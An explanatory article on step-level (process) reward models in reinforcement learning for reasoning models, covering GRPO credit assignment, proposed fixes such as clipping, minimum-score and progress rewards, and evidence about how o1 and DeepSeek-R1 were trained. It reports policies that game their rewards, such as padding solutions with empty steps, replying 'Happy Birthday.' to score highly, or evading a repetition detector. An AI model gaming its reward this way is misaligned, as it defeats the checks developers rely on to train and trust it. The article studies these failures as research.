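| Step | PRM score | Normalised score | Advantage, step rewards | Advantage, answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | +0.71 | +2.12 | +1 |
| A2 | 0.9 | +0.71 | +1.41 | +1 |
| A3 | 0.9 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1 |
| B1 | 0.9 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −1 |
| B2 | 0.1 | −1.41 | −2.83 | −1 |
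| B3 | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1 |

The step rewards put the largest penalty on B2, where the mistake is. B1 is as sound as A1 but still gets a large penalty, because its sum includes every step after it. A3 gets less credit than A1 only because fewer steps come after it.

DeepSeek compared step rewards with outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and step rewards did better on both benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath* presents this result as a graph, without exact numbers. Both rewards came from trained models, so the experiment did not test step scores against an exact answer check. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported that automatically labelled step rewards gained only 1–2% over outcome reward models in similar work, and thought this raised serious doubts about their usefulness.

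GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The training improved the accuracy of majority voting but not the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts. It made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve sometimes.

Reinforcement learning also optimizes the reward it is given even when that reward is wrong, and step labels contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong, citing a discussion on the dataset's public code page.

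### Rewards for padding

A sum of step scores grows with the number of steps. Five sound steps scored at 0.9 each add up to 4.5. If the policy adds ten trivial steps that the PRM scores at 0.99 each, the total rises to 14.4, although the solution is no better. The normalisation in DeepSeek's version doesn't remove this incentive to add steps, because any step that scores above the group's mean adds to the advantage of every step before it.

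Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding step scores to an answer check. The scores came from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd-style rollout labels. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98 but made no progress on the problem. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but every positive score added to the sum, and the solution's total reached 146.42. A correct answer earned 5, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned more.

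The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model writes its most likely solution. Training lasted five epochs (passes through the training problems).

| Reward in training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% |
| Answer check and summed step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| The same, normalised as in DeepSeekMath | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
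| Answer check and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Answer check and step differences (Delta) | 30.7% |
| Answer check, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model (ORM) did not help, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures. The summed step scores harmed training, and normalising them delayed the harm but did not prevent it.

The last three rows show two fixes. Clipping replaces each step score $r_k$ with $\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold, so a step that scores below $\eta$ reduces the total reward and no step can increase it. With $\eta=0.9$, the five-step solution above and its padded version both earn 0.

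Delta replaces each step's score with the difference $r_k-r_{k+1}$ between that score and the next step's. The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets none because the answer check covers it. The rewards add up to the first step's score because the other terms cancel, so both versions of the example earn 0.9. The rewards from any later step onward add up to that step's own score, so padding the solution after that step can't raise their sum.

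Gao and colleagues also built artificial solutions by taking correct ones and repeating steps or adding nonsense. With two better-known remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, some of these still scored higher than the original solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists later fixes, including a length penalty for each step based on a trained estimate of the reward model's bias.

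The evidence that the repairs stopped the damage is clearer than the evidence that they improved the policy. In the table, training with Clipping and Delta together scored 0.9 points higher than training with the answer check alone. Across six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination consistently did better than the answer check alone, except in the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model's most likely solution. The strongest model was already close to its limit, and its accuracy on that measure rose only from 83.30% to 83.38% on MATH.

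### Taking the lowest score

DeepSeek later counted PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing of step rewards for failures of this kind. Their method, PURE, takes the lowest step score instead, as best-of-N often does. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return credited to step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

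The steps up to the worst one share the blame because they led to it, and the steps after it count for nothing. In practice PURE uses a smooth version, which weights each step's reward so that low scores dominate:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i .$$

Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$. At that value, the ten trivial steps in the earlier example raise the total from 0.90 to 0.94, instead of from 4.5 to 14.4.

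They trained their PRM on PRM800K and used it on policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The policy had learned to plan without ever solving the problem, rather than to pad its solutions. In one example, about rotating a complex number, it wrote three steps of planning and then six of working, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the planning high scores and the wrong steps low ones, so summing made the planning more likely and the wrong working less likely.

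With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and a policy trained on step scores reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps needed with an answer check. But the policy still eventually learned to exploit the PRM, in one run at training step 270. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right and can't detect that nothing further will follow. The minimum probably contributes too, because an extra solution step can lower it but never raise it. This removes the reward for padding but also encourages very short replies.

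Their remedy was to add answer checks. The mixed runs used step scores on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and answer checks on only 800 of them. The figures are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer check only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
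| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as the answer check, and the mixture did best on all three models. The size of its lead in the last row is less certain, because 4.5 of the 5 points by which it beats the answer check come from one contest, AMC23, where the scores are consistent with a set of 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averages 46.0% and the answer check 45.3%. The table also reports each run's best checkpoint, which makes a method that later collapses look better than it is.

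An answer check can also reward bad solutions. In a run with a reward mixture that doubled the step rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the check and earned reward, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving them no reward hardly helped, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the researchers' detector missed.

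### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues changed what the score measures. Instead of asking how good a step is, they ask how much it helps. They call the completer the prover, $\mu$. If $V_\mu$ is its chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, the reward for step $i$ is

$$A_i=V_\mu(s_1,\dots,s_i)-V_\mu(s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the prover succeeds 30% of the time from the problem alone, and 50%, 80% and 100% of the time after the first, second and third steps. The steps earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy then restates the problem ten times, the prover's chance of success doesn't change, so the restatements earn nothing. If one step lowers the chance and a later one restores it, their rewards cancel out. Over a whole solution, the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, which can't exceed 1 however long the solution is.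 The researchers trained a model to estimate these chances, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

Another experiment rewarded each step with the prover's chance of solving the problem from that point, rather than the change in that chance. The policy then began its solutions with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there. A capable prover can still solve a problem after such a line, so the line gets a high score even though it doesn't help solve the problem.

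Using the policy itself as the prover, with a single attempt, adds nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already pushes the policy in that direction. A very weak prover fails from every point and a very strong one succeeds from every point, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A useful prover lies in between. Setlur and colleagues suggest giving the policy several attempts and counting any success. With $K$ independent attempts, a chance of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose two candidate steps leave the policy with chances of 10% and 30%. With four attempts, these become 34% and 76%, which doubles the gap. With 32 attempts, they become 97% and almost 100%, so the gap nearly disappears.

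According to the theoretical analysis, the guaranteed improvement from an update grows as the prover's scores vary more among the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order to the policy. Neither condition requires the prover to be better than the policy at solving problems. In the experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

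The policies were Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on MATH. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward gave over 7% higher accuracy than the outcome reward alone, and the smaller model reached the baseline's accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The policy also solved more problems when allowed up to 128 attempts at each, an improvement that DeepSeek's training had not achieved. These gains are much larger than those Gao and colleagues obtained, though the models and baseline were different.

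However, progress rewards move further from the original purpose of process supervision. Setlur and colleagues reject the view that a step reward should measure mathematical correctness, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Training a PRM on rollouts requires many extra completions. Implicit PRMs avoid this cost by reading step rewards out of a model that has learned only whether whole solutions succeed. The reward for a step $s_i$ compares two language models:

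$$r_i=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(s_i\mid x,\,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,\,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, $\pi_\phi$ is a model trained on outcome labels, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards over a solution predicts whether the answer is right. If this training has doubled the probability of a step, the step earns $\beta\log 2\approx0.69\beta$, and if it has halved the probability, the step loses the same amount.

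*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level labels did not improve them further. An implicit PRM is still a language model and could in principle solve problems itself, but getting better at scoring did not generally make it better at solving them.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings the idea into reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes the method. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions and a program checks the answers. The implicit PRM needs only these outcome labels, so PRIME can derive step rewards during training without a separate labelling stage. The update combines the step rewards with the outcome rewards, comparing each solution with the average of the others in its group. For outcome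 rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct solution gets an advantage of 1 and each of the others gets −0.33. Unlike GRPO, PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation.

Training the reward model on the policy's own new solutions also helps it keep up as the policy improves. DeepSeek had tried to do this by retraining its reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with PRIME from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, against 39.5% for the starting model. SimpleRL-Zoo, which used the same starting model and followed DeepSeek-R1's recipe, averaged 48.0%. PRIME's advantage is small, and the two models come from separate projects, so the difference may not be due to the step rewards. Cheng and colleagues also point out that implicit PRMs still rely heavily on answer checks. Because their only labels come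 from outcomes, they can't supervise problems without answers, unlike a PRM trained on human labels.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the method to agents, which are models that act over several turns, and treats each action as a step. It uses the policy from before the latest update as the reference model and learns from pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other. Comparing attempts suits tasks that lack the simple right or wrong outcome PRIME requires.

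### Step, outcome and mixed rewards

None of the policies in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, and the most direct recent comparison used a far smaller one. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and varied only the reward. A program, rather than a PRM, computed the step reward. It compared each of the model's calculations with those in the dataset's human-written solution, and the reward was the share that matched, minus a penalty if the model's solution was more than one and a half times as long as the reference. Because the reward was based on a share, padding a solution with extra steps didn't increase it the way it can when step scores are summed.

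| Weight on steps / on answer | Test accuracy | Valid reasoning, of 45 solutions | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 25 | 3.0 |
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% | 27 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% | 18 | 3.6 |

The step reward scored 10 points higher than the answer reward. It also contained more information, because it drew on human-written working whose last calculation usually gives the answer. Mixing the two rewards with a weight of only 0.1 on steps unexpectedly did worse than using the answer reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict, but they ran each condition once and report no measure of chance variation, so the drop may be noise.

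Palandye and colleagues write that the step reward produced more valid reasoning and solution lengths closer to the reference, but their own measurements show the reverse. With step rewards alone, only 10 of the 45 solutions had valid reasoning, the fewest of any condition they examined, and solution lengths were furthest from the reference. The model often contradicted itself in its longer solutions. Adding a small weight on the answer raised the number of solutions with valid reasoning to 27 and lowered accuracy by under 3 points. The sample is small, and they warn that judgements from GPT-4o, which they used to classify errors, may not match human ones. Still, this is a clear case of step rewards improving the answers without improving the reasoning as a whole.

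*GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares step rewards from a trained Skywork reward model with step rewards based on changes in the policy's own belief as the solution develops. In models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the belief-based rewards did better and produced shorter solutions. They also gave the highest average accuracy among the GRPO variants compared. If this holds more widely, step rewards may help without a separate PRM for the policy to exploit.

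GRPO with a plain answer check arguably already contains a step reward. Suppose two of the four solutions in the earlier group begin with plan A and two with plan B, and the only right answer comes from a solution that used plan A. Plan A's tokens receive +1.73 from one solution and −0.58 from the other, a total of +1.15. Plan B's tokens receive −0.58 twice, a total of −1.15. If the solutions are equally long, the update favours plan A just as it would if a rollout label had scored plan A at 0.5 and plan B at 0, because the group serves as a small set of rollouts from each plan. Setlur and colleagues give the same reason for not using the policy as its own prover, which is that outcome rewards, averaged over enough samples, already credit each step with its effect on the policy's chance of success.

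The argument works best for the opening steps, where several solutions may share the same text. Long solutions soon diverge, and each later step then gets only the advantage of its own solution. The argument also fails when every solution in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. A step reward from another source can still favour the attempts that got furthest. Setlur and colleagues tested this on problems that their starting policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The policy trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of them than the one trained on outcomes alone.

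## What is known about how OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI has never published the reward it used to train o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. The company had argued for process supervision in May 2023. Most published experiments with step rewards use small open models, so they cannot show what OpenAI did with a large one. OpenAI has since deprecated o1 and withdrawn its two early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, from its API. The available information consists of a few statements by OpenAI and its researchers, and a larger body of inference by outsiders.

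### What OpenAI has said

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, OpenAI says it used a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm to teach the model to think productively in its chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI says the training taught the model to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working.

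All of this is consistent with rewarding the final answer, each step, or both. OpenAI also calls the training "highly data-efficient", which could suggest step feedback, since step labels carry more information per solution. It could equally suggest answer checks, which need almost no human labelling, or mean that the model learned more from each token than in pretraining.

OpenAI found that a model reasoned better when it was trained with reinforcement learning to generate and refine its own chains of thought than when it was trained on reasoning written out by people, which is the obvious approach. This convinced the researchers that they could scale the method up, according to an OpenAI statement that Nathan Lambert quotes in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post on his newsletter, Interconnects.

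Two other accounts agree that the model had to develop its own way of reasoning. In October 2024, three o1 researchers gave a talk with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). One of them, Giambattista Parascandolo, explained that people hardly ever write down their inner monologue. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that most written text records only the end product of someone's thinking.

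These remarks indicate that o1's reasoning did not come mainly from imitating human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues counted as a form of process supervision. They do not rule out another form, in which a PRM trained on human judgements of model-written steps, such as those in PRM800K, rewards the model's own reasoning.

OpenAI also says it can't train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, because it wants to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning. Read strictly, this would rule out rewarding steps because people approve of them, but it might still allow rewarding steps for being mathematically correct.

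At the October talk, someone asked the researchers whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on mathematics. They disputed that o1 was good only at mathematics, pointing to its results in other subjects, but did not say whether there was such a reward model. When asked whether the same data would have worked as well without the new algorithm, Parascandolo said no.

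### The people who worked on it

OpenAI's published list of o1 contributors has 21 people in its top research category, "foundational contributors". Four of them, Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which has ten authors. A fifth co-author, Bowen Baker, appears further down the list. Francis Song, another foundational contributor, co-wrote the DeepMind comparison of process and outcome supervision. That comparison's lead author, Jonathan Uesato, worked on testing whether o1 had dangerous capabilities.

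The list shows as close a connection to outcome supervision as to process supervision. Cobbe and Kosaraju were also the first two names on the 2021 GSM8K paper, which trained verifiers on final answers alone. Their co-authors on that paper included Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 research overall, and Lukasz Kaiser and Mark Chen, who were also in its leadership. OpenAI therefore had people on the project who knew both methods well. The list is alphabetical within each category and does not describe what anyone did, so it can't show which method they chose.

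### Years of work on mathematics

Lightman and Noam Brown, another foundational contributor, described the development of o1 in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and he and his colleagues had built various "bespoke systems" for it. After a number of fixes and changes, a model trained with the o1 method scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of those systems. When the model got stuck, it also wrote that it had gone wrong and went back to look for a better path, which Lightman had not expected from a program that predicts one token after another.

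Brown said that the researchers had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. They eventually tried simply letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline, and it then developed these abilities "almost emergently". He also said that a lot of the earlier research had not worked out. At the October talk, one of the speakers said there had probably been hundreds of failures, but did not describe any.

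Lightman did not say which bespoke systems o1 had overtaken, but the PRM from *Let's Verify Step by Step* would fit the description. If it was one of them, OpenAI replaced its best-known product of process supervision with a simpler approach, though some of the same people built both.

OpenAI continued its mathematics work after o1. Alexander Wei, a core contributor to o1, explained to Scientific American how OpenAI came to prepare a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. He said he belonged to a team called MathGen.

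The reports about Q* are much weaker evidence. In November 2023, during a leadership crisis at OpenAI, the press reported leaks about an internal model called Q*. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, Lambert quotes the central claim, that the model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. The reports were unconfirmed and did not explain how the model worked. Brown has since confirmed that o1's code name was Strawberry, and Core Memory's introduction to a January 2026 interview with Tworek states that he worked on Q* before it became Strawberry and then o1. That makes it more likely that Q* was an early stage of the same project, but it is not evidence of how o1 was trained.

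The leak still influenced the debate. Lambert based his first explanation of o1 on his earlier guess that Q* combined step rewards with a tree search over lines of reasoning.

### Four candidate methods

In a lecture in late 2024, the computer scientist Sasha Rush grouped the possible explanations into four "suspects". To see how they differ, suppose that in the fraction problem discussed earlier, the model reaches 5x = 2(3x − 7), wrongly expands it to 5x = 6x + 14 and answers −14 instead of 14.

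| Candidate | How the developer would use this attempt |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | Discard it because the answer is wrong, and train on attempts that reached 14 |
| Process rewards | Have a PRM score every line, so that the sound lines earn credit and the wrong expansion does not |
| Search | Abandon the branch at the wrong line, try other continuations of the line before it, and train on the best path found |
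| Learning to correct | Keep the wrong line, add one that notices the mistake, continue to 14, and train on the whole text |

The candidates can overlap. For example, a search needs a way to score its branches, and a PRM could do this. Rush thought that an approach involving process rewards was the most likely.

Whether o1 uses search is the easiest question to test, at least for the released model. Lambert reports that an OpenAI representative told developers that o1 is a "model" and "not a system". The sample chains of thought that OpenAI published also each run forward as a single text. In one, the model tries to decode a cipher by counting letters, tests anagrams and substitutions, and then finds that averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters gives the answer. It abandons several ideas and writes that they failed, whereas a search program would delete those branches.

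OpenAI could still have used search during training and then taught the model to reproduce the results as continuous text. Brown's comments make this less likely but do not rule it out. He noted that Monte Carlo tree search had worked for the board game Go but not for poker, the subject of his early research, and he valued o1's approach because it worked across many domains. It would also be odd to describe a tree search as a clean way of letting the model think for longer.

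Learning to correct, in the sense of deliberate training on constructed examples, fits poorly with Brown's statement that self-correction emerged. Lambert's experience with Tülu 3, an open model he helped to train with rewards for final outcomes alone, gives Brown some outside support. When Lambert's team continued training well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. A model can therefore pick up at least the wording of self-correction without a dataset of corrections. OpenAI may still have used a few constructed examples to get started, since Brown said "almost" and Lightman's "fixes and changes" could refer to many things.

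Guess and check is fairly consistent with what OpenAI has said, particularly if it includes reinforcement learning that also makes failed attempts less likely. o1 improved most on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. On writing and other tasks without a clear right answer, it improved less or not at all, and on some of these tasks people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. Brown said o1 is strong in science and mathematics partly because problems in those fields tend to be easier to verify than to solve.

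However, this pattern could have come from training with either answer checks or step scores, because PRMs also work best in mathematics, where it is clear whether a step is right. Ease of checking also doesn't fully explain the pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with fixed answers, o1 improved on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. All three subjects are equally easy to mark, so the differences probably reflect how much each depends on long chains of reasoning.

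### Lambert's two readings

In his first post, from September 2024, Lambert suggested that process rewards were central to o1's training. He expected OpenAI to score each step as well as the answer, because credit assignment is hard over very long chains of reasoning. The policy could then start again from the first bad step, which would produce several attempts with the same beginning but different rewards. He also thought the released model wrote several candidates for each step, rated them itself and continued from the best one.

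Two of Lambert's arguments for this concerned the released model. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, a high price for a model he thought was no larger than GPT-4o. He concluded that the extra cost came from generating and rating candidates that users never saw. He also reasoned that, to plot accuracy against test-time compute, OpenAI must have had a way to control how much computation the model used, such as changing the number of candidates per step.

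Neither argument is strong. A price depends on the work behind each token, but also on what customers will pay and the cost of serving long chains. In his second post, from December 2024, Lambert explained how OpenAI could have drawn the chart without search. It could have sampled many answers to each problem, grouped them by length and plotted the average accuracy of each group. Each group would need enough answers to every problem, or the long answers would come mostly from hard problems and the comparison would be misleading.

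By then he had dropped both search and step rewards from his explanation. In the second reading, OpenAI trained o1 on many varied problems with verifiable results, such as mathematics questions, code with tests and instructions with checkable constraints, and based the reward on checking those results. This would also explain the claim that the training was data-efficient, since such problems give a much clearer signal than human preferences between two chat replies.

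The second reading removes PRM scores from the main reward but still includes some feedback on steps. Lambert suspected that when the model got a wrong answer, OpenAI used another language model to find where the reasoning had failed and write a better next step, from which the original model could try again. He calls this very close in spirit to process rewards. The other model would look only at some steps of failed attempts, though, instead of scoring every step of every attempt. In a footnote he adds that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, though he didn't expect it to have used them at scale. This use of a second model to judge steps is as speculative as the first reading.

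### Sutskever's description

The most direct statement about o1's reward comes from Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025. Sutskever said that in current reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of small actions before it produces a solution to a problem. Developers then grade the solution and use that one score as the training signal for every action. He said this is how o1 and R1 "ostensibly are done".

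That is outcome supervision, and the man describing it was a foundational contributor to o1 and co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. His account deserves more weight than any outsider's reconstruction, but not complete trust. He had left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before the release, and "ostensibly" is a strange word for someone who was there. He may have chosen it because of his duty of confidentiality, or he may have been repeating what everyone assumes. He was also giving a simple example on the way to another point, and may have left out details that didn't matter for it.

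Sutskever also discussed value functions, which estimate the chance of success from an unfinished solution, as a PRM trained on rollout labels does. With a good value function, a model that abandons a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn that starting it was a mistake, without waiting for a final answer. He said value functions did not currently play a prominent role, but he fully expected developers to use them in future, "if not already". He thought anything achieved with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly.

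If he is right about that, OpenAI did not need step scores to produce o1, though they might have helped. DeepSeek-R1 later supported this view by showing that outcome rewards can be enough to train a strong reasoning model. It can't show how OpenAI trained o1, since two developers can reach similar results by different methods.

The evidence favours Lambert's second reading over his first, but not conclusively. The first depended heavily on there being a search, which OpenAI's description contradicts, and the only account of the reward from someone who worked on o1 agrees with the second.

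### Four ways the earlier work could have mattered

Even if OpenAI trained o1 without step rewards, its research on process supervision could have influenced the model through people, data and graders, or the general idea of using computation for checking. The contributor list documents the influence through people. Several contributors had years of experience with step labels and knew what had failed.

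The idea of spending computation on checking answers is also well supported. OpenAI used a trained scorer to choose among o1's attempts, much as it had in its two earlier studies of verifiers. On the AIME, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a "learned scoring function" raised it to 93%. Some of the gain from 83% to 93% may come from the larger number of attempts. For a programming olympiad, a version of o1 with extra training wrote many candidate programs, and OpenAI used tests and a learned scoring function to pick 50 for each problem. These programs scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for programs picked at random.

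o1 also does much of its checking within its own chain of thought, so it needs less help from a separate verifier. But this idea had other sources besides process supervision. Brown took it from games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, spent about 30 seconds on a move, and was noticeably weaker than the best human players if it had to move at once. McGrew dates OpenAI's serious work on reasoning to 2021, two years before *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In that year Parascandolo was already asking GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop had sold if it sold 29 bags and then 17, at 7 kilograms each. The model answered 46, but when he asked it to think first, it worked out 203 + 119 = 322.

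There is less evidence about the data and graders. The scoring functions show that OpenAI had trained graders for o1's solutions, but it has not said whether they learned from answers, steps or something else, or whether it used them to train o1. PRM800K might have helped to train the graders or to select good early examples for the policy. Its labels had probably lost much of their value by the time of the release, though, since o1 solved 94.8% of MATH problems in one attempt, and on ProcessBench, o1-mini was far better at locating errors than a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write complex chains of reasoning more than a year before the release, but he offered no direct evidence.

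The evidence is weakest for the use of step rewards in the main reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has not mentioned them in any public statement, and Sutskever did not include them in his description. The company may have tried them as one of its hundreds of failures, or used them for a limited purpose that its researchers had no reason to mention.

Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how a core team of three at OpenAI later spent two months preparing a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time on tasks that are hard to verify. Olympiad problems require proofs, and a program can't grade a proof by comparing its last line with an answer key. A grader for proofs has to assess the argument itself, whatever reward OpenAI used for o1.

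## How open reasoning models were trained

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published details of the rewards it used in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and which methods it abandoned. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards based only on checks of its final answers and their format, using no step labels or reward model.

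### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

The model received a short prompt with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program checked each solution for two equally weighted rewards. A solution earned the accuracy reward if its answer was right or, for programming problems, if its code passed a set of tests. It earned the format reward if it used the tags. GRPO, the algorithm from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, then compared each solution's total reward with its group's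 average.

Suppose one of the 16 solutions is right and all of them have the correct format. Every token of the right solution gets an advantage of +3.87, and every token of the others gets −0.26. The right solution may be thousands of tokens long and include several false starts, which get the same +3.87 as the lines that solve the problem. A PRM would normally give the false starts lower scores. An outcome reward does not penalize a wrong turn if the model recovers from it, so the model can learn to backtrack.

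Each update used 512 solutions, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions to roughly 200,000 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, although nothing rewarded length directly. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

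While working on an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero stopped to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presents such self-correction as emerging from the reward, but some of it may have come from the base model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a large amount of worked reasoning, so it probably contained similar phrases.

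DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Such training can therefore improve a model whose earlier training data contained no text from o1, though this model scored far below R1-Zero.

Model size seems to matter a great deal. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their longer solutions became repetitive. The method began to work well at 32 billion parameters. Qwen2-Math-7B is a partial exception, perhaps because of its specialised mathematical pretraining. The published step-reward experiments discussed earlier used policies with at most 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what step rewards would add to a model as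 large as R1-Zero.

### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward models in response takes a lot of compute and complicates training. Both objections apply to outcome reward models as much as to process reward models.

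DeepSeek was already familiar with process supervision when it dismissed the method. Peiyi Wang, who shares the main credit for R1-Zero with Daya Guo, was first author on *Math-Shepherd*, which used rollouts to label steps.

An appendix on unsuccessful attempts makes three further points about PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
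- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which brings back the cost of retraining.

DeepSeek accepts that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but reports that in its own large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation they required.

DeepSeek's strongest point about reasoning models is the difficulty of defining steps, since a chain of thought has no natural divisions and often returns to earlier ideas. Its point about reward hacking is consistent with the padded solutions and "Happy Birthday" replies that smaller policies learned to write. But "inevitably" is too strong, because Cheng and colleagues got their best results by adding a few answer checks to a PRM, and several of the other repairs also kept training stable for as long as it ran. DeepSeek gives no measurements from its own attempts,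 so outsiders cannot tell which kind of PRM it used or how it combined the scores.

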